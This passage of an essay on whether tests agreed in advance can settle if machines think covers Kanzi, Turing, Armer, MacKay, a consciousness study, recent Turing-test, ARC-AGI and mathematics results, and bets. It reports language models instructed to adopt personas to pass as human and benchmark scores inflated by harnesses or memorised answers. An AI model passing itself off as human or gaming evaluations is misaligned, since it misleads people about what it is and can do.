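Savage-Rumbaugh answered this criticism with a better experiment. In a study published in 1993, she and her colleagues gave Kanzi 660 spoken requests, many of them odd enough that he was unlikely to have heard them before. In some trials the speaker stood behind a one-way mirror to avoid giving him visual cues. He responded correctly to 72 per cent, compared with 66 per cent for a two-year-old girl called Alia. A critic who still said that Kanzi only copied his teachers would have been ignoring the evidence. And since Alia did no better, anyone who says that a two-year-old understands such requests needs a reason to deny that Kanzi does.

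In 2017 the linguist Robert Truswell went back to the published results for the bonobo Kanzi and the girl Alia and picked out the requests that mentioned two things joined by "and", such as a request to fetch two objects. Alia got about 68 per cent of these right and Kanzi only about 22 per cent, often because he dealt with just one of the two things. Truswell concluded that Kanzi understood words and some word order but didn't group words into phrases as Alia did. Such grouping was a new requirement, and Kanzi failed it. But it doesn't seem evasive, because linguists had thought that grammar depends on grouping since well before Kanzi was born, Alia met the requirement most of the time, and the results could have shown that Kanzi met it too.

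## Whether criteria agreed in advance can settle the question

Arguments about what a critic used to demand of apes or machines would be much shorter if the critic had written the demand down. Several people, most famously Turing, have therefore proposed that both sides agree on a test before any machine can pass it.

### Turing's offer

Turing rejected answering "Can machines think?" by studying how people ordinarily use the words, because that would turn the question into an opinion poll. He asked instead whether interrogators in his imitation game would go wrong as often with a machine as they do when a man tries to pass for a woman. An error rate of 30 per cent appears in his forecast for about the year 2000, though people often quote it as his pass mark.

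Turing accepted that a machine might think so differently from a human that it would fail the imitation game. He called this a very strong objection to the game, but said that it need not trouble us if a machine plays well anyway. Defenders of machine thought who agree to the test on these terms can therefore claim a pass as a success and still dismiss a failure.

Turing also thought that most opponents who argued from mathematical logic would accept the test, and that those who demanded consciousness could be persuaded to. But some people believed that God gives souls only to human beings, or hoped that machines couldn't think because the consequences would be dreadful. He wrote that they "would probably not be interested in any criteria". No advance agreement is possible with such people, though they also can't be evading a standard they never accepted.

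Turing was too optimistic about the critics who demanded consciousness. Wolfe Mays, a colleague at Manchester University who had helped to build a logic machine, replied in *Can Machines Think* (1952) that even if a parrot talked and argued like a man, we would be reluctant to credit it with conscious thought. Mays cited John Locke in support, but Locke had written that people would call such a bird "a very intelligent rational parrot". Mays may still have been right, and he refused so early that nobody can accuse him of changing his standard. His refusal also meant that Turing's game could never have settled anything between them.

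### Armer's milestones

In 1960, Armer proposed something less ambitious than a single decisive test. He wanted milestones that only humans could reach at the time and that everyone agreed required thinking. With such milestones, enthusiasts couldn't choose a task their machine already performed, and critics couldn't easily deny later that the task required thinking.

Chess shows how hard it is to find such a milestone. In 1960 no machine played chess well, and people generally thought that it required thinking. But Jefferson and Polanyi had already dismissed chess as a milestone, so if everyone had to agree, the most reluctant critic could block any proposal.

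"Requires thinking" is also ambiguous, as Hofstadter's reaction to Deep Blue showed. It can mean that people think when they perform the task, or that nothing could perform it without thinking. Armer needed critics to grant the second, but few people are in a position to promise that about a machine nobody has built.

### Von Neumann's challenge

The mathematician John von Neumann let the critic choose the task. After he gave a talk on computers at Princeton in 1948, someone in the audience objected that a mere machine can't really think. Von Neumann replied that if told *precisely* what a machine couldn't do, he could always make one that did just that. The physicist Edwin Jaynes, who was there, reports the exchange in *Probability Theory* (Jaynes, 2003).

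Jaynes's account appeared 55 years after the talk, but von Neumann made a similar claim in writing in another 1948 lecture, *General and Logical Theory of Automata*. He relied on a result by Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts about networks of simplified nerve cells. Each cell fires shortly after it receives enough stimuli through its excitatory inputs and none through its inhibitory ones.

Suppose a lamp should light when exactly one of two switches is on. A cell that switch A excites and switch B inhibits fires only when A alone is on, and a cell wired the opposite way fires only when B alone is on. Either can trigger a third cell that lights the lamp. More complicated rules need more cells, but McCulloch and Pitts proved that a finite network can carry out any behaviour that someone can describe "completely and unambiguously" in words.

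Von Neumann saw that the network might still be too large to build, and that some abilities might be too hard to describe. He could explain how to recognise a triangle, then one with curved sides, then one that only shading suggests. But he doubted that a description of everything we see as alike could be kept to a practical length. The simplest description of that ability might be the wiring of the visual brain itself. If so, a critic who can't say precisely what a machine lacks isn't necessarily being evasive, because the missing ability may be too hard to describe.

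The challenge also involves building a different machine for each task, whereas Descartes demanded a single machine that could cope with all the situations of life. One way to build the network is to give it a separate cell for every situation on a list, which would produce something like Blockhead. Someone who thinks Blockhead has no intelligence can accept the whole theorem and still deny that the resulting machine thinks.

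### MacKay's version

Donald MacKay, a British physicist who studied information and the brain, made the same point, though not in response to a challenge from an audience. In *Mind-like Behaviour in Artefacts*, a paper he presented in November 1950, he suggested that a mechanism might in principle match "all describable forms of human behaviour", including the behaviour from which we infer that other people have minds.

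He gave an illustration two years later in *From Mechanism to Mind*, a lecture published as MacKay (1953). He imagined a printing machine with a vocabulary of 5,000 English words that picks each word at random, with probabilities that depend on the words before it. After "eaten my", for example, words for food become more likely. A person could teach the machine by correcting its output, or it could in principle learn from a large enough supply of English text. This is recognisably the idea behind a language model. It avoids part of von Neumann's difficulty, because engineers can train such a machine to converse without first describing conversation completely.

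MacKay concluded that an artificial organism could in principle meet any test of mind stated in terms of its activity, since builders could remedy each deficiency once someone specified it. He thought it "worse than folly" to keep searching for something no machine would ever do. But he denied that passing such tests would guarantee a mind. On whether an artificial personality could be fully human, his answer was the Scottish verdict of "not proven". He also warned that anyone who framed a strict test for consciousness might fail it in everyone else's judgment. Hauser made the same demand for parity forty years later, when he wrote about his calculator.

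His argument is a problem for Armer because once critics publish a task as a milestone, engineers can build a machine that performs it and does little else, as IBM did with Deep Blue.

### The regress argument

MacKay's two claims, that machines can meet any test of performance and that meeting it guarantees nothing, suggest a general argument against advance agreement:

Every criterion either describes performance alone or mentions thought or feeling. If it describes performance alone, a critic can later say the performance is only evidence. If it mentions thought or feeling, nobody can check it by performance. So no criterion can both be checked and bind the critic.

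The argument threatens a regress because a critic who abandons one performance can name another, and later abandon that one too.

Premise (1) leaves out criteria about a machine's inner workings, such as having a workspace or not relying on stored answers. Researchers can check these by examining the machine. But a critic could also call a workspace mere evidence, so the argument still works if we replace "performance" with "anything that people can observe".

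Premise (2) depends on what "can" means. Someone who has promised to repay a loan can refuse to, but the promise still binds them. Likewise, a critic who has written "by understanding a lease I mean answering these questions correctly" can later call the answers mere evidence, but everyone will see that the critic has changed position. Critics can more easily deny such a change if they never said whether the test defined the ability or only provided evidence of it, which is a good reason to ask them beforehand.

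Premise (3) is false if checking means gathering evidence. A doctor who questions and watches a patient has checked whether the patient is in pain, even if the doctor reaches the wrong conclusion. If checking means obtaining proof, nobody can check anyone else's pain, so the argument also rules out criteria for human feeling. The premise is more plausible for language models because of the gaming problem.

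The regress argument shows that no criterion can force a determined critic to concede. But determined people can reject evidence for almost anything, and agreeing on a criterion in advance can still be useful if it makes it obvious when a critic abandons it.

### Four more modest agreements

Suppose a programmer says a machine understands leases, and a solicitor doubts it. They plan to give the machine fifty leases it hasn't seen and ask it questions such as whether the tenant may sublet.

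They could agree on a change in confidence instead of a verdict. Jaynes gives the example of clouds in the morning, which don't prove that it will rain but make rain more plausible. Suppose both parties accept that a machine that understands leases would pass 80 per cent of the time, and one that doesn't would pass 20 per cent of the time. If the solicitor starts with a probability of 0.1 that the machine understands, then by Bayes's theorem a pass should raise it to 0.31 and a failure should lower it to about 0.03. If the programmer starts at 0.6, a pass should raise it to 0.86 and a failure should lower it to 0.27. They will still disagree after the test, though by less if the machine passes repeatedly. Four passes would take the solicitor to about 0.97, but only if the tests are independent, which they may not be, since a shortcut that worked on one set of leases would probably work on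 all four.

They could also *list the ways of passing that would not count*. Shannon and McCarthy identified one in 1956, 25 years before Block, when they objected that a machine could pass Turing's test by using a lookup table. The solicitor might rule out human help and any lease that was in the training data. If the machine passes in one of these ways, the solicitor can dismiss the result without being suspected of evasion. If it passes in some other way, the solicitor can no longer use the most obvious excuses. But nobody can list a shortcut they haven't thought of. The list also has to name particular methods, because an entry such as "by computation" would bring back Meszar's flexible rule.

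A third party, such as a retired judge, could write the questions, keep them secret until the day of the test and mark the answers. The programmer then couldn't build a machine for just those questions, and neither side would mark its own work. But the judge would decide only whether the answers were right, and the solicitor could still deny that right answers show understanding.

*An Analysis of Turing's Criterion for 'Thinking'* (Proudfoot, 2022) gives the third party a larger role. On its response-dependent reading of Turing, the average interrogator's impression is enough for a machine to count as thinking, so nobody who accepts this criterion can later object that the interrogator was fooled. But the solicitor has little reason to accept it, and the parties might end up arguing about who is average.

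An agreement is easiest to enforce when it is about a narrower property than understanding, such as answering questions about unfamiliar leases as accurately as experienced solicitors do. A machine that does this has the property, so a fair test with enough questions can settle the matter. The test does not help settle whether the machine understands the leases.

Giving a narrower property the old name causes trouble. In *On a Functional Definition of Intelligence*, Sritriratanarak and Garcia (2023) propose defining intelligence by a system's inputs and outputs and separating it from sentience and agency, which is a sensible way to make the question testable. But they also define sensations by function, so a robot that monitors its battery and goes to recharge does what a hungry animal does. They conclude that, functionally, artificial sensations have existed for decades, and they count a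 robot that models its own position as self-aware to an extent. Anyone may define technical terms this way, but a reader who hears that a robot is hungry will suppose that it feels something. Someone who relies on that impression to defend claims about machines has lowered the standard.

### When the agreed test was a bad one

Agreeing to a test in advance doesn't make it a good test. Suppose someone promises to concede that a well is safe if its water is clear, and the clear water then makes people ill. They may have to pay if they bet on it, but it would be absurd to expect them to keep calling the well safe. Similarly, a critic who agreed to a bad test of thinking ought to say that the test was bad, even if a machine has just passed it.

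Sritriratanarak and Garcia defend people who have given up the Turing test in this way. They consider language models somewhat intelligent, but deny that rejecting the test now moves the goalposts. In their view, Turing wrongly assumed that great skill in conversation implied intelligence, because he didn't foresee what statistical methods could do with modern quantities of data and computing power. The AI researcher François Chollet provides some independent support, having argued in 2019, before chatbots became famous, that skill at any one task is a poor measure of intelligence. But a statistical approach was perhaps easier to foresee than Sritriratanarak and Garcia suggest, since MacKay described one in 1952.

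An honest correction looks much like evasion from outside, since in both cases someone agreed to a test, lost and then rejected the test. The critic can make the difference clearer by conceding that the machine passed the test they chose and saying which assumption behind it was false. That keeps the agreement without pretending to believe its conclusion. The critic should also have less credibility when they propose the next test. Someone who has to do this five times is either a poor judge of tests or isn't relying on them. The same applies to an enthusiast who keeps explaining away a machine's failures.

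### A contest between two theories of consciousness

Neuroscientists have tried something close to these agreements. In a 2025 study in *Nature*, the Cogitate Consortium tested global workspace theory against *integrated information theory* in human brains. Integrated information theory, proposed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, holds that consciousness depends on how far a system's parts affect one another as a unified whole. The dispute matters for machines too, because supporters of Tononi's theory generally hold that an ordinary digital computer has next to no consciousness, whatever program it runs, whereas workspace theory allows that the right program might be enough.

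Supporters of both theories planned the study with researchers who were committed to neither. Before the experiments, they registered the design, the conflicting predictions and how they would interpret each outcome. The 256 participants looked at clearly visible faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. The researchers recorded brain activity with scanners, magnetic sensors and, in some patients, electrodes inside the skull.

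| Question | Integrated information theory | Workspace theory | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is there information about the picture? | The back of the cortex is enough | The frontal cortex should have it too | Both areas had some, but the frontal cortex lacked certain details, such as orientation |
| How long does the activity last? | As long as the picture | A burst when the picture appears and another when it vanishes | Some activity at the back lasted as long as the picture, but there was generally no burst when it vanished |
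| Which areas synchronise? | Areas at the back, for as long as the picture lasts | Frontal and visual areas, briefly | Frontal and visual areas did, but there was no lasting synchrony at the back |

The consortium concluded that the results supported some predictions of each theory and seriously challenged both. Neither side gave up its theory. Supporters of integrated information theory emphasised the lasting activity at the back of the brain and suggested that the recordings might have missed the synchrony. Supporters of workspace theory emphasised the information in the frontal cortex and suggested that participants may not have attended to the moment when the picture vanished.

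Both explanations could be right, and researchers can test the one about attention by asking participants to report when each picture disappears. But the supporters offered both explanations after seeing the results. The agreement to register predictions stopped each side from claiming afterwards that it had expected only the results it got right. Because neutral researchers had run the experiments, neither side could simply declare itself the winner.

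The agreement did not bind people who hadn't joined it. After the consortium announced its first results in 2023, 124 researchers signed an open letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience. They complained that the experiments had tested idiosyncratic predictions with no real logical connection to the theory's core ideas. If they were right, even a complete success would have done little to support the theory. The same problem would arise if a machine passed a test only loosely connected to thinking.

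The missing burst is also a reason for caution about criteria for machines. If someone had decided before the experiment that a conscious machine must show a burst of activity both when a picture appears and when it vanishes, the human participants would have failed that test, as far as the recordings could show.

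## What happened when stated criteria were met

The Turing test is the best-known criterion that people stated before any machine could meet it, and language models have now passed it in its usual form. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) describes experiments whose first results came out in March 2025. Jones and Bergen kept Turing's arrangement of one interrogator, one person and one machine, with both text conversations side by side and a five-minute limit.

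Interrogators who can't tell the person from the machine should pick the machine as the person about half the time. Jones and Bergen therefore registered a criterion in advance: a model would pass if interrogators did not identify the person significantly more often than chance. They recruited 126 students and 158 paid online participants and analysed 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages per game.

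Jones and Bergen instructed some models to adopt a *persona*, that of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. They gave others only the goal of seeming human and some background information, such as recent news. They also included the 1960s chatbot ELIZA to check that interrogators could spot a weak machine. They later repeated the experiment with 15-minute conversations, using GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5.

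| Machine | Share of interrogators who took it for the person, 5 minutes | 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | not tested |
| GPT-5 with persona | not tested | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 38% | not tested |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | not tested |
| ELIZA | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | not tested |

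All the models with a persona met the criterion. Without a persona, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa met it among the online participants but not among the students.

### Whether it was a pass, and of what

One objection is that the researchers did part of the work by writing the persona. Jones and Bergen answer that every program needs instructions of some kind, and that developers could train the same behaviour into a model. That is a good reason to say that the machine passed, but it doesn't show that the model could have worked out for itself how to seem human. Bergen doubts that it could, according to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*. The human witnesses had no such coaching, and Jones and Bergen suggest that people might have matched GPT-4.5 if someone had told them to play a slangy nineteen-year-old too.

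A stranger objection is that 73 per cent is too high. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025), which criticises an earlier experiment by the same researchers, argues that a machine should never score above 50 per cent if the test is whether it is indistinguishable from a person. The objection has some merit, because anyone who knew the result could reverse each interrogator's guess and be right nearly three times in four, so the conversations did differ in some detectable way. Jones and Bergen reply that two people would also differ in how human they seemed. Turing asked whether interrogators would guess wrong, and in this experiment they mostly did.

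The more important dispute is about what passing the test shows. Turing imagined interrogators asking about sonnets, sums and chess. In these experiments, interrogators made small talk in 61 per cent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. Their verdicts were more accurate than usual when they judged a witness human because it didn't know something. A few judged ELIZA human because they didn't expect an AI to be so rude.

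Bergen conceded that a machine had passed, published the result, and concluded that the test increasingly measures humanlikeness instead of intelligence. This looks like the behaviour that accusers complain about, but his reason also applies to machines that fail. GPT-4o without a persona did no better than ELIZA, although GPT-4o can write working programs and ELIZA can only rearrange what people type. This is evidence against the test as a measure of intelligence, and it doesn't depend on wanting to exclude the machine that passed.

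Other reactions are harder to assess. Scientific American remarks that the achievement barely made the news. A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum's page on the study, *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, thought we shouldn't say AI had passed until it passed under further conditions. Whether that is evasive depends on what the contributor had accepted before.

Two Finnish researchers, Segersven and Henttonen (2026), made a clearer prediction in *Cultural Competence in Context*. They expected a model to fail in Finnish, because it would have seen less Finnish text and because everyday Finnish differs so much from the written language. In May 2026 they tested ChatGPT 5.2 with 36 participants. To avoid writing the persona themselves, they gave the model the description of the experiment and had it write its own instructions.

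Seventeen of the judges' final verdicts were right, 16 were wrong and three were undecided. Segersven and Henttonen reported that the model had passed and that their prediction had failed. Judges were wrong most often when they relied on style, because many took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human author.

With so few judges, though, the result is also compatible with a fair amount of skill at spotting the machine. On the researchers' scale, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect identification, the average was 0.03, with a margin of error from about −0.30 to 0.36. A criterion of "not significantly better than chance" is easier to meet in a small study, which can miss a real difference. Jones and Bergen's result is more convincing because they had far more games and interrogators did identify ELIZA.

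Segersven and Henttonen propose treating the Turing test as a measure of whether a machine can pass as a member of a particular community. In an earlier test among rock climbers, a model's answers got the slang and the facts right but were unconvincing about fear and the discipline of training. Sociologists had already run imitation games between human groups for two decades, so this interpretation wasn't invented to deal with ChatGPT.

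### The bet for 2029

Someone who thinks a five-minute Turing test is too short can point to the stricter rules of a bet made in 2002. The software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet that no computer would pass the test by 2029, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet that one would. The $20,000 stake goes to a charity of the winner's choice. *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) sets out the procedure.

Three judges each interview four candidates, one computer and three people, for two hours apiece. That makes 24 hours of interviews in a single trial. The computer has to do two things:

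- convince at least two of the three judges that it is human;
- look at least as human as two of the three people, when the judges rank all four candidates and the organisers compare the median ranks.

A committee chooses the judges and the human candidates. Kurzweil and Kapor each have one seat, and the third member is supposed to hold a middle position. Under the rules, a computer that passes "is considered to have demonstrated human-level intelligence". This removes the ambiguity that lets the losing side say afterward that a test was only evidence.

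But even these rules leave room for argument, because they require at least three trials per session without specifying how many the computer has to pass. Suppose a computer has an even chance of fooling each judge, independently of the others. Ignoring the ranking, it then has an even chance of passing any one trial, so it would pass at least one of three trials 87.5 per cent of the time, but all three only 12.5 per cent of the time. Kurzweil may also call for extra sessions if he can pay for them, and a single pass before the deadline wins him the bet.

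Kurzweil and Kapor may also change the rules if they find them unfair or inconsistent with Turing's aim of detecting human-level intelligence. If Bergen is right that interrogators now look for humanlikeness, Kapor could propose judges who ask harder questions, but the change would need Kurzweil's agreement, or the committee's if either man is unavailable.

The bet runs until the end of 2029, and the five-minute results don't decide it. Barnett (2020) posted the question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* on the forecasting website Metaculus, where forecasters gave Kurzweil's side an 85 per cent chance in October 2025. In May 2026 La Nación's *Es científico, trabajó en Google* reported that Kurzweil still predicted a pass in 2029.

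Kurzweil has also declined to lower the standard. In 2014, contest organisers announced that Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that posed as a thirteen-year-old Ukrainian boy, had passed the Turing test by fooling a third of its judges. They had treated Turing's forecast for 2000 as his pass mark. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) recounts that Kurzweil found the chatbot lacking, published a transcript of his conversation with it, and expected a long period of dubious claims.

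### ARC-AGI and its stopping rule

Chollet had argued that skill at any one task is a poor measure of intelligence, and his criterion for AGI has no passing score. In December 2024 he wrote that AGI will have arrived when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI.

He published this rule on the day OpenAI's model o3 became the first machine to do well on ARC-AGI-1, the test he had released in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to infer how the first grid in each pair becomes the second, then apply the same change to a new grid. o3 scored 75.7 per cent, or 87.5 per cent with much more computing power. His 2019 argument had already implied that no single test would be enough, and he published the rule before either of the two later versions of the test existed, though the timing is still a little awkward for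 him.

The second version, from March 2025, kept the coloured grids but made the puzzles harder for machines. The organisers run a yearly contest with strict limits on computing costs. According to ARC Prize, 1,455 teams entered in 2025, the best scored 24 per cent, and nobody won the grand prize. Commercial models scored higher outside the contest, where computing budgets could be larger.

ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaced the grid puzzles with small turn-based games that have no instructions, so the player has to discover the controls, the rules and the goal. People can solve all of the games, and the score depends on how few actions the player needs. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives the best models at the time 0.43 and 0.18 per cent. GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8 per cent by the summer, and GPT-6 Astra's two scores, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent, followed in September.

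The two scores differ because of the *harness*, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. Under ARC Prize's Standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it writes down. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves its hidden reasoning from one turn to the next and condenses long histories. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that much of the press, including TNW, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8, which came from the Standard harness. The fair comparison is between the two models' Standard scores, 62.7 and 7.8, which is still a very large jump.

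The lower number may not be the right one for comparing Astra with people. A person playing one of these games can remember what they were thinking a minute ago without relying on notes, so the demand for parity gives some support to the Provider Adapter. OpenAI had also complained about the Standard harness five weeks before Astra's launch, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). With OpenAI's settings, Sol finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first. OpenAI had products to sell and complained after disappointing scores, but anyone can check whether the settings make a difference, and they do. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7 per cent even when set to use no extended reasoning.

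The Standard harness is still better for comparing different companies' models, because every model gets the same interface. It also guards against harnesses that supply some of the ability themselves. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, from a company that makes harnesses, claims an almost perfect score for Claude Opus 5, which has 30.16 per cent on the official list. The higher score is the company's own figure and does not show how much of the result is due to the model.

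Before launching the test, ARC Prize's researchers had expected that machines would still need more actions than people even when they solved a game. With the adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels, and the organisers conceded that their expectation had been wrong. They also said that they were not claiming Astra is AGI, and their co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". This was consistent with their statement at the launch in March that a top score wouldn't prove AGI.

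Their justification is that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, whereas much of life has neither. This fits Chollet's rule so long as someone can produce further tasks that ordinary people find easy and Astra doesn't. Many such tasks may well exist, especially in kitchens and on building sites. But ARC Prize says it is considering tests of open-ended innovation and of *recursive self-improvement*, in which an AI system improves itself or its successors. Ordinary people don't find these easy. ARC Prize hasn't yet treated a machine's failure at such a test as a reason to withhold the term AGI. If it did, it would be abandoning the stopping rule and adopting a standard that most people fail.

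The rule's other weakness is that nobody can observe that a suitable task is impossible to create, because the designers may just not have thought of one. They could make the rule usable by setting a time limit in advance, for instance by agreeing that AGI has arrived if a well-funded search finds no suitable task in two years. They may soon need such a rule, because the time between a new test and a high score has fallen from about five years for the first version to about six months for the third.

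### Fermat's last theorem

Armer's 1960 paper mentions a critic who would accept that machines think only after a machine had proved Fermat's last theorem. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *x*^*n* + *y*^*n* = *z*^*n* when *n* is greater than 2. Fermat claimed a proof in about 1637 but never wrote it down, and mathematicians had failed for three centuries to find one.

This was an absurd requirement for thinking, because every human being alive in 1960 failed it too. It makes more sense as a promise about what would change the critic's mind. But it has become a weaker test since Andrew Wiles completed a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1994, because language models now learn from text that includes his argument. A machine that reproduced it would meet the criterion but show very little, and the critic could fairly remain unconvinced, just as OpenAI refused to count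 remembered answers on SWE-bench.

The nearest substitute is a problem that nobody has solved. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an OpenAI executive, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists these problems, explained that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that contained the solutions. This was useful, but it wasn't what Weil had claimed, and he deleted the announcement.

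A better case followed in January 2026. GPT-5.2 and Harmonic's Aristotle system produced a proof for problem 728 on Bloom's list, which asks when one product of factorials divides another. Aristotle wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The mathematician Terence Tao judged that the systems had solved the problem more or less autonomously. However, people had given some feedback on an earlier attempt, and they later found similar results in the literature.

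Checking a proof in Lean gives unusually strong evidence that it is correct, but only for the statement as written in Lean. People still have to confirm that this statement expresses the original problem, which was difficult for number 728 because Erdős had worded it loosely. They also have to search for earlier solutions, since the check doesn't show whether a proof is new or copied.

OpenAI has since made a much bigger claim, that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the *cycle double cover conjecture*. The conjecture is that any network of points joined by lines has a set of closed loops that together use each line exactly twice, provided no single line is the only connection between two parts of the network. In a cube, for example, the outlines of the six faces use every edge twice. Mathematicians have been trying to prove the conjecture since the 1970s. The announcement is OpenAI's own, so it carries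 less weight than number 728 until mathematicians outside the company confirm the proof.

If a machine proves a theorem that had defeated professionals for fifty years, a person who shared the critic's standard in 1960 ought to be impressed. That person could still say that proving theorems doesn't require thought, but this would be a remarkable claim about such a hard problem. It would be easier to dispute whether the machine was doing what a mathematician does, and the record of how it found the proof would then matter more than the proof itself.

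### Bets, forecasts and a contract

Bets have an advantage over other predictions because the loser usually has to admit losing. In 1968 the chess master David Levy bet John McCarthy and others that no computer would beat him in a match within ten years. Levy won. He then offered $1,000 to the makers of the first program that could beat him, and the magazine *Omni* added $4,000. In 1989 Deep Thought, a forerunner of Deep Blue, beat him in all four games, and its makers collected the money. There was nothing to argue about because Levy's claim was only about chess, not thinking.

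A more recent bet came closer to the question of understanding. In 2022 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, was discussing programs that draw pictures from descriptions. A reader called Vitor argued that the programs made mistakes because they had no real internal model of the world. Alexander bet that by June 2025 a program would manage to draw at least three of five difficult scenes, such as a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth.

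Three months later Alexander announced that he had won. Other readers objected that the pictures weren't quite right, independent judges agreed with them, and he withdrew the claim. He had lowered the standard by accepting near misses as successes, the reverse of what critics do when they raise it. In 2025 a newer OpenAI model drew all five pictures correctly. The terms were specific enough to show that the first claim of success was false and the later one true. They couldn't settle whether drawing the raven correctly takes a model of the world, which was Vitor's original point.

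Gary Marcus also committed himself in advance when he offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet in 2022 that AI would not manage three of five tasks by 2029. The tasks were understanding films, understanding novels, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, writing long programs without errors from a plain description, and translating mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. Musk didn't accept, but the list still lets anyone check whether Marcus demands more in his later objections than he did in 2022. The five tasks are so varied that his demand for generality in 2026 can't be new.

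Fixing the conditions in advance also has a cost. A long-running question on Metaculus asks when the first "weakly general AI" will appear, and requires a single system that can do four things:

- pass a text-only Turing test of the kind that would have won the silver medal in the Loebner Prize, an annual contest for chatbots;
- score at least 90 per cent on a test of common sense called Winogrande;
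- do as well as the top quarter of candidates on the mathematics section of the American SAT exam, after seeing fewer than ten such exams in training;
- explore all 24 rooms of the 1984 video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play.

These terms were sensible when language models could barely do arithmetic. The Loebner Prize has since stopped running, and a model trained on much of the web has probably seen hundreds of SAT papers. A system could prove new theorems and still fail to meet the terms because of the SAT papers in its training data. Someone who says that weakly general AI hasn't arrived may be correct under these terms, but this no longer tells us much about how general the machines are. Changing the terms would make them more relevant but would be unfair to people who had already made forecasts. Metaculus can avoid both problems by leaving the old question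 unchanged and opening a new one.

OpenAI and Microsoft chose experts instead of fixed conditions. Under terms they announced on 28 October 2025, an independent panel would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. Such a declaration affects Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology. Previously, OpenAI could decide this itself. The change stops an interested party from judging its own claim, but the panel must still decide what AGI is. An earlier agreement had reportedly used a threshold of about $100 billion in profits, which is easier to verify but has very little to do with whether a machine thinks or understands.

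The 2025 provision may no longer apply in its original form. Brockman's remark that people may date AGI to about the time of Astra wouldn't have triggered it in any case, because a prediction about what people will say isn't a declaration under a contract. OpenAI's executives can speak quite freely about AGI in interviews because what they say there doesn't change anyone's rights.

### The claim in *Nature*

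In February 2026 four academics argued in a comment invited by *Nature*, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), that there was no need to wait for a panel. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their conclusion that current systems are generally intelligent "by reasonable standards". One of the four is the linguist Leon Bergen, who is not the Bergen of the Turing test study.

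Chen and colleagues argue mainly that we should judge machines by the same standard as people. General intelligence means being good at many kinds of task, and no person is good at all of them. We don't deny that a physicist is intelligent because she can't speak Mandarin, so we shouldn't require a machine to be perfect, know everything or resemble us. Today's models converse, write, program and do mathematics at a level that would easily satisfy us in a person. Chen and colleagues think that people who still refuse to call the models intelligent are relying on anthropocentric bias.

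According to the extract in Conffab's *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), Chen and colleagues open with the Turing test. They present it as a test of flexible, general competence and say that machines now seem to have it, citing GPT-4.5's 73 per cent. The study can't support that conclusion, because few of its interrogators tested anyone's reasoning and GPT-4.5 did far worse when it dropped the slang. Their better evidence is the range of things the models do outside the test, and their argument would lose little without the 73 per cent.

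Marcus replies that benchmarks measure particular abilities under controlled conditions, so success on them doesn't establish general intelligence. He is right that general intelligence doesn't automatically follow, but the same is true of school exams and job interviews, and we treat a person's success across many of them as evidence of general ability. Marcus has to show, for each kind of task, that such success is weaker evidence in a machine. Sometimes it is, for example when the test answers have leaked.

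*Turing cycles* (2026) accepts more of the argument and objects mainly to the question. It criticizes Chen and colleagues for treating "general intelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" as the same thing. A reader can accept that chatbots have general intelligence, in the sense that it isn't confined to one kind of problem, without accepting that they are the AGI that companies have promised investors. If Chen and colleagues' comment establishes only the first claim, its conclusion is more modest than its title.

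Neither side has obviously changed its standard. Chen and colleagues appeal to Turing's, which predates every machine in dispute, and they could have lowered their standard only if they had previously held a higher one. Marcus was already asking for generality in 2022. The two sides disagree about how much evidence of generality is enough, which in Armer's terms is a dispute about where to put the lower bound.

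### How many of these are evasions

Machines have met four of these criteria fairly clearly: the five-minute Turing test, a near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 (with the adapter), Levy's challenge and Alexander's five pictures. There is no good evidence in any of these cases that a named critic accepted the criterion as sufficient for thought or general intelligence and then dropped it only to avoid crediting the machine. Some of the people who were unimpressed by the Turing test result may have done so, but nobody has compared their reactions with what they said before 2025. The documented retreats are by enthusiasts, Alexander and Weil, who both claimed a success too early and withdrew the claim when others checked it.

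Finding no evasion in these four cases doesn't mean that evasion is rare. People who write down a criterion, register a prediction or stake money on one are probably the least likely to evade, because everyone can see what they promised. The charge is mostly made against people who never wrote anything down, and their earlier standards are the hardest to recover. A better estimate would require surveying many sceptics about what would change their minds, waiting until a machine does it, and then surveying the same people again.

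## Whether the dispute is about machines or about words

Suppose two people agree about everything GPT-6 Astra can do and everything that happens inside it, but disagree about whether it thinks. They may disagree only about what the word "thinks" means. If so, a critic who refuses to say that machines think is not evading or defending any fact.

### Submarines that swim

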